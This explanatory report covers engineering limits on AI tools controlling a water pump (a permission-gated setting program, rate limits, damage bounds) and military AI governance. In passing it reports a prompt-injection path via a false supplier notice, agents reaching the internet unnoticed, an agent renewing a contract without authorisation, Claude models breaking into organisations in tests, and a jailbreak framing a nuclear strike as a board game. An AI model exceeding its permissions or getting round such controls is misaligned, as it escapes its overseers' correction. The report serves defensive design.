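| Pump adviser, a model | Approved manuals and one pump's measurements | Propose a new setting |
| Setting program, ordinary software | The proposal and an operator's confirmation | Change that pump's setting within fixed limits |

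The old control software still accepts only the supervisor's login, so the setting program holds that login. The rest of the system can use the program only to change the setting of one named pump. Each confirmation from an operator creates a permission that works once and expires after ten minutes. The network blocks every other route from the AI tools to the control software. Because the setting program holds the login and is the only route, it is a valuable target, and engineers should keep it small enough to test thoroughly.

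The redesign also closes the indirect paths. The pump adviser cannot read work orders, and an engineer must check suppliers' attachments before they enter the manual library. The technicians' form has fixed fields for the sender, the pump model and the subject. None of the form's text goes into the pump adviser's prompt, because putting it there would repeat the boundary laundering in the three-agent experiment.

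When the false notice about worn seals arrives, the mail reader fills in a form and the pump keeps running as before. A technician may notice that the utility does not own that type of pump. If he believes the notice, he can still ask an operator to lower the pressure. The redesign does not protect the utility from that mistake, but it leaves the decision to someone who can phone the supplier.

Even after a change is confirmed, the setting program accepts only values within the pump's normal range and moves the setting by at most 2% of the pump's maximum pressure in any hour. The supervisor has to use the control panel to make a larger change. If all of these controls fail, an interlock at the pump house still prevents dangerous pressures. A one-way gateway could carry the pump's measurements to the adviser without letting the adviser send anything back.

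### A bound on the damage

With a rate limit, engineers can calculate how far a setting could move before somebody notices:

greatest change = change allowed per hour × hours until detection

If the setting program lets the setting change by at most 2 percentage points an hour, and the utility detects a wrong setting within three hours, the setting moves by at most 6 points. A pump at 60 per cent of its maximum pressure would still be at 54 per cent or more. This holds even if the model is malicious and the operator confirms every proposal without reading it, as long as the program enforces the limit and nobody changes the pump's setting outside the program.

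Engineers can also work backwards from the largest drop the town can tolerate. If they decide that is 4 points, they can cut the detection time to two hours or lower the limit to about 1.3 points an hour.

Before each change, the program should check how far the setting has moved in the previous 60 minutes. If it instead gave a new allowance at the start of each clock hour, an agent could use one allowance at 9:59 and another at 10:00. The setting could then move by 8 points between 9:59 and 12:59, because those three hours touch four clock hours. Engineers also have to add stopping time to detection time and round any part of an hour up to a full one. If stopping the system takes half an hour, the bound rises to 8 points, because the program would allow a fourth change of 2 points three hours after the first. Ten pumps with separate limits could each move by 6 points at once, so the utility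 also needs a limit for the whole network.

Detection time is harder to establish. It has to be the longest plausible time, not the average, and it should come from tests with a pressure sensor that the AI tools cannot influence. If nobody looks at the readings over a 60-hour weekend, the formula gives 120 points, more than the pump's whole range. OpenAI took 54 days to raise the alarm after its agents first reached the internet, and no practical hourly limit would do much to restrict the total change over such a period.

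The bound also measures the change in a setting rather than the harm to people. A drop of 6 points may go unnoticed on an ordinary night but leave firefighters short of water during a large fire. A rate limit is useless for actions that do their damage the first time, such as launching a missile or publishing a secret.

### Where these limits fail

Permissions tend to grow. After a quiet month, the night shift may ask for 4 points an hour, which doubles the bound to 12 points. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen what AI systems may do, even where people begin carefully. Permissions can also grow without anyone asking. OpenAI warns that an update can let a read-only connection write, and advises blocking new functions until the responsible person has reviewed them. Reviewers may struggle to keep up, since the share of new MCP servers built with AI assistance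 rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026, according to Stein. One remedy is to give every permission an end date, so that someone has to justify renewing it.

A sequence of actions can cause harm even when each one is permitted. Suppose the order writer drafts a work order to take a backup pump out of service for inspection, and the pump adviser proposes lowering the main pump by 2 points. A technician approves the first and an operator approves the second. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the town with low pressure and no backup pump. Closed valves on the backup water supply similarly worsened the accident at Three Mile Island.

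In an office example from OpenAI, an agent is allowed to pay invoices from approved suppliers up to a certain amount. It notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to end, and renews it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount are within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a new contract for the company. OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as single ones. The number of combinations grows quickly, since 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting the order in which an agent uses them. The utility can avoid some of this testing by limiting the outcome directly, for example by blocking any change to a pump while its backup is out of service, but an engineer still has to think of that rule.

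People also get around controls that slow them down. If confirming a 2-point change takes five minutes and several screens, an operator may give the assistant the supervisor's password again. Stein mentions that one popular coding agent has a "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting, which lets it carry out many steps from a single request. Other users keep the control but stop paying attention to it, and Meta acknowledges that a person may confirm a warning blindly. OpenAI advises telling users which rule blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, since unexplained refusals can drive them to less protected tools. A utility can also let routine changes through quickly and save the slower checks for rare, serious ones. This gives up some protection, but less than is lost when operators learn to bypass a strict control.

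## Military rules, company contracts and agreements between states

The water utility's operator could undo most of the redesign by giving the assistant the supervisor's password. An army could likewise switch off the approval step in a drone, because technical limits do little to stop the people who control them. Laws, contracts and agreements between states are supposed to constrain those people. The table lists the main ones for military AI as of late 2026.

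| Instrument | Connection it limits | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | AI to weapons that choose their own targets | The Pentagon | Senior Pentagon officials | No approval, or internal discipline |
| US law on AI and nuclear weapons (2024) | AI to nuclear command | The US government, as stated policy | Congress, through general oversight | No set penalty |
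| Senate draft of the defence bill for 2027 | AI to autonomous weapons and nuclear launch | The Pentagon, if the draft becomes law | The Pentagon's testing office and Congress | Congress could cut funds |
| AI companies' contracts | AI to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | The Pentagon, as a customer | Mostly the Pentagon itself | The model refuses, or the parties go to court |
| US–China statement of November 2024 | AI to the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, politically | Nobody | Diplomatic protest |
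| UN resolution 80/23 | AI to nuclear command | Nobody, since it is a recommendation | Nobody | Criticism |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | None | Both governments, politically | Nobody | Loss of trust |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | AI to military decisions | Unclear without a published text | Nobody | Unknown |

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires anyone who wants to build one to pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban such weapons or require a human in the loop.

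The review takes place before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Senior officials must be satisfied that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Defense also requires evidence that the weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. A 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

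The exemptions listed in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) include supervised systems that defend bases and their personnel against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot in automatic mode is one such system, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Cyber weapons are also exempt, which would include the military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar fear. Decision-support software falls outside the directive, so the chain that led to the attack on the lorry in the orchard would have needed no senior review.

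The word "appropriate" has no clear definition. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises this, and adds that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, considered the basic approach sound. There is a good argument for some flexibility, since a person can supervise a slow underwater vehicle much more closely than a missile interceptor. But outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the standard, because the process is largely secret.

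### The revision ordered in 2026

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports his reasons. The Pentagon wants autonomous vehicles to hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Michael argued that such systems carry different levels of risk and that the policy should be updated more often as technology and threats change.

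A space-based interceptor is hard to write rules for. It would attack missiles, not people, and waiting for human approval might make it useless. But if it mistook a satellite launch for an attack, it could start the kind of crisis that nuclear warning officers avoided in 1979 and 1983.

On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so this section describes the 2023 rules.

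The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than requiring an officer to approve every attack, because the attacks continue if the officer leaves the room. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and does not authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

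### What Congress has passed and proposed

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The act includes no penalties or inspections. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy document that any administration can replace, made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. This seems to include judging whether a warning is real.

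In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in its draft of the next defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. The prohibition would also seem not to cover a false AI briefing that persuaded a president to launch, since the president would still make the decision.

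For other weapons, the draft specifies part of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would need a way to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also write the directive's review into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it on its own. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

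The draft would create a repository of failures and near misses. The House included a similar programme for AI incidents in its bill, which it passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). If it does not do so before the new Congress meets in January, both bills lapse.

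A Pentagon review ordered on 27 October could affect connections sooner, although its purpose is to speed up adoption. Michael asked an advisory board to study how the Pentagon can use commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. The board has 12 months and will examine security requirements, suppliers' access to data and how AI models are managed, according to MeriTalk. It will also consider a security approval that several parts of the Pentagon would accept. This would avoid repeated checks, but one mistaken approval could let a flawed product onto many networks at once.

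### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it drop these restrictions and allow "all lawful use." When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

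Anthropic's narrow limit on weapons would have allowed Claude to recommend the lorry in the orchard as a target, because an officer approved the attack.

The government had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The judge found that the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not apply to a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

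On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment, but the judges considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

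Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling, but the second designation remains in force despite the California judgment. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the designation does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

### Who should set the limits

A commander needs to know that a tool will work when lives depend on it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. A refusal during an air-defence battle could kill the people the system protects. The problem grows if a targeting chain contains models from several companies with different restrictions, because officers may not know which model will refuse or when.

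Democratic accountability is another argument for the Pentagon's position, because voters can remove the officials who decide how the country uses force but not the managers of a software company. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose which wars its aircraft fight in. The Pentagon can also argue that "all lawful use" is a limit, since commanders remain bound by the law of war and the directive. A company's ban on "fully autonomous weapons" might block a defensive interceptor that must fire before anyone could approve it.

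NSPM-11 made much of this argument government policy. Contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum, and waivers can last at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the memorandum as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

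One argument for company limits is that a developer has usually seen more of its model's failures than any customer has, so it may reasonably refuse to sell the model for a task it considers unsafe. Anthropic's later discovery that Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests supports that caution.

"All lawful use" is also a weak limit because the law leaves so much to the Pentagon. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise its directive without asking Congress. A contract is one of the few restrictions it cannot change alone. Anthropic had been open about its terms. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the ruling, did not think the law treats "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain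 risk. The Pentagon could have bought a different model without blacklisting the company.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon can accept some limits. In principles published on 8 July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes the company's view that firms should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. The principles leave open who decides whether a use violates one of these limits, which may matter more than how similar the limits are to Anthropic's.

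The danger of a sudden refusal is a good reason to test a model thoroughly and to forbid its supplier from changing it during operations, but a weaker reason to forbid exclusions that both sides accepted before the purchase. Contracts are a fragile safeguard because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier or an open-weight model, and because a company sees little of what happens on a classified network. A refusal trained into the model works without supervision, but it can also fail. Touchent got past such refusals by presenting a nuclear strike as a board game.

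### Official texts and officials' remarks

The United States and China have agreed on human control in increasingly broad terms, but the broadest version has the least evidence to support it. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, their governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (official wording, quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The statement does not mention warning systems or the advice that leaders receive.

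In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Roughly 115 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia, the two states with the most nuclear weapons, were among those that voted against.

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, each government published its own account. The Chinese one affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". The American one announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. War on the Rocks notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

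The account of the understanding from the Shenzhen meeting in November comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions". He added that AI should not independently authorise major military operations. The first commitment would cover every drone strike, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Even the broader commitment might allow AI to initiate attacks, as the American doctrine envisages, if a person monitoring the attacks counts as "involved".

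### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The member states of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

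About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a legally binding agreement remained possible.

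The International Committee of the Red Cross saw a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and that restricts all other autonomous weapons. It pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the previous month.

### Why software is hard to verify

Suppose a treaty limits missiles to one warhead each, and a country with 1,000 missiles has secretly put a second warhead on ten of them. Inspectors who open 50 missiles at random have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. After five such inspections, the chance is about 92 per cent if nobody removes the extra warheads between inspections. Removing them takes time and equipment, and satellites might detect it.

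If the treaty requires human approval before any of 1,000 drones can attack, the owner can load approved software before the inspectors arrive and replace it after they leave, with no visible change to the drones. The inspectors could check every drone and find nothing wrong, and all 1,000 could still violate the treaty in a battle a week later.

Engineers can compute a short digital fingerprint of the program installed on a drone and compare it with that of an approved version. If inspectors can trust the equipment that reports the fingerprint, a match shows that the approved version is installed at that moment, but the owner could install a different one later. Even unlimited access to a model would not reveal everything it might do, because experts cannot reliably predict its behavior from its internal numbers, and its answers can change when someone repeats a question.

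States also have good reasons to refuse inspectors access. An inspector who learns how a drone recognises tanks also learns how to disguise a tank from it. A country can often prove how many missiles it has without revealing much about how they work, but with software, the evidence an inspector needs is largely the same information the state wants to keep secret.

Some limits leave physical evidence that investigators can check. A drone with no radio receiver, for example, cannot receive human approval after launch, whatever its owner claims. Investigators could examine wreckage and casualties for signs that a state had broken a ban on weapons that target people. They could also use tamper-resistant logs to check whether a person approved an attack, but only if the state agreed to release them. A hand-operated switch between an AI system and a launcher is also easy to inspect, but no nuclear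 power is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its command centres.

### Treaties and confidence-building measures

*Confidence-building measures* are voluntary steps by which rivals share information or communicate to reduce the risk of unintended conflict. According to War on the Rocks, they are more realistic for AI than arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and no great power seems eager for new limits. Violations of limits on AI would also be hard to detect, and states are reluctant to restrict a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge.

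The Cold War provides the main precedents. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to reduce dangerous encounters at sea. In 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Russia about interference in the American election. This history shows that rivals will keep and use such channels, but it is much harder to establish whether the messages prevented a war.

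According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China came close to war in spring 2026 over a false intelligence report written by AI. An incident channel might have helped, because one government could have used it to ask the other whether the reported event was real. The answer might have been a lie, but officials would have had another source to check. Such a channel needs no inspectors and reveals few secrets.

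The channel is less useful if nobody notices the incident for weeks, as happened at OpenAI. A government would also have to decide that an embarrassing failure was worth reporting to a rival. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, has advised American negotiators to consider what information they can expect in return for what they share. Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

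A treaty would create a legal obligation, but without verification a state can break it in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then ran a biological weapons program, Biopreparat, for years. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines relies heavily on states' own reports, yet its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. Countries that want to restrict autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the UN convention, as the mine ban's supporters did, so that no single state could veto the text. They would probably finish sooner, but the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless those countries joined.
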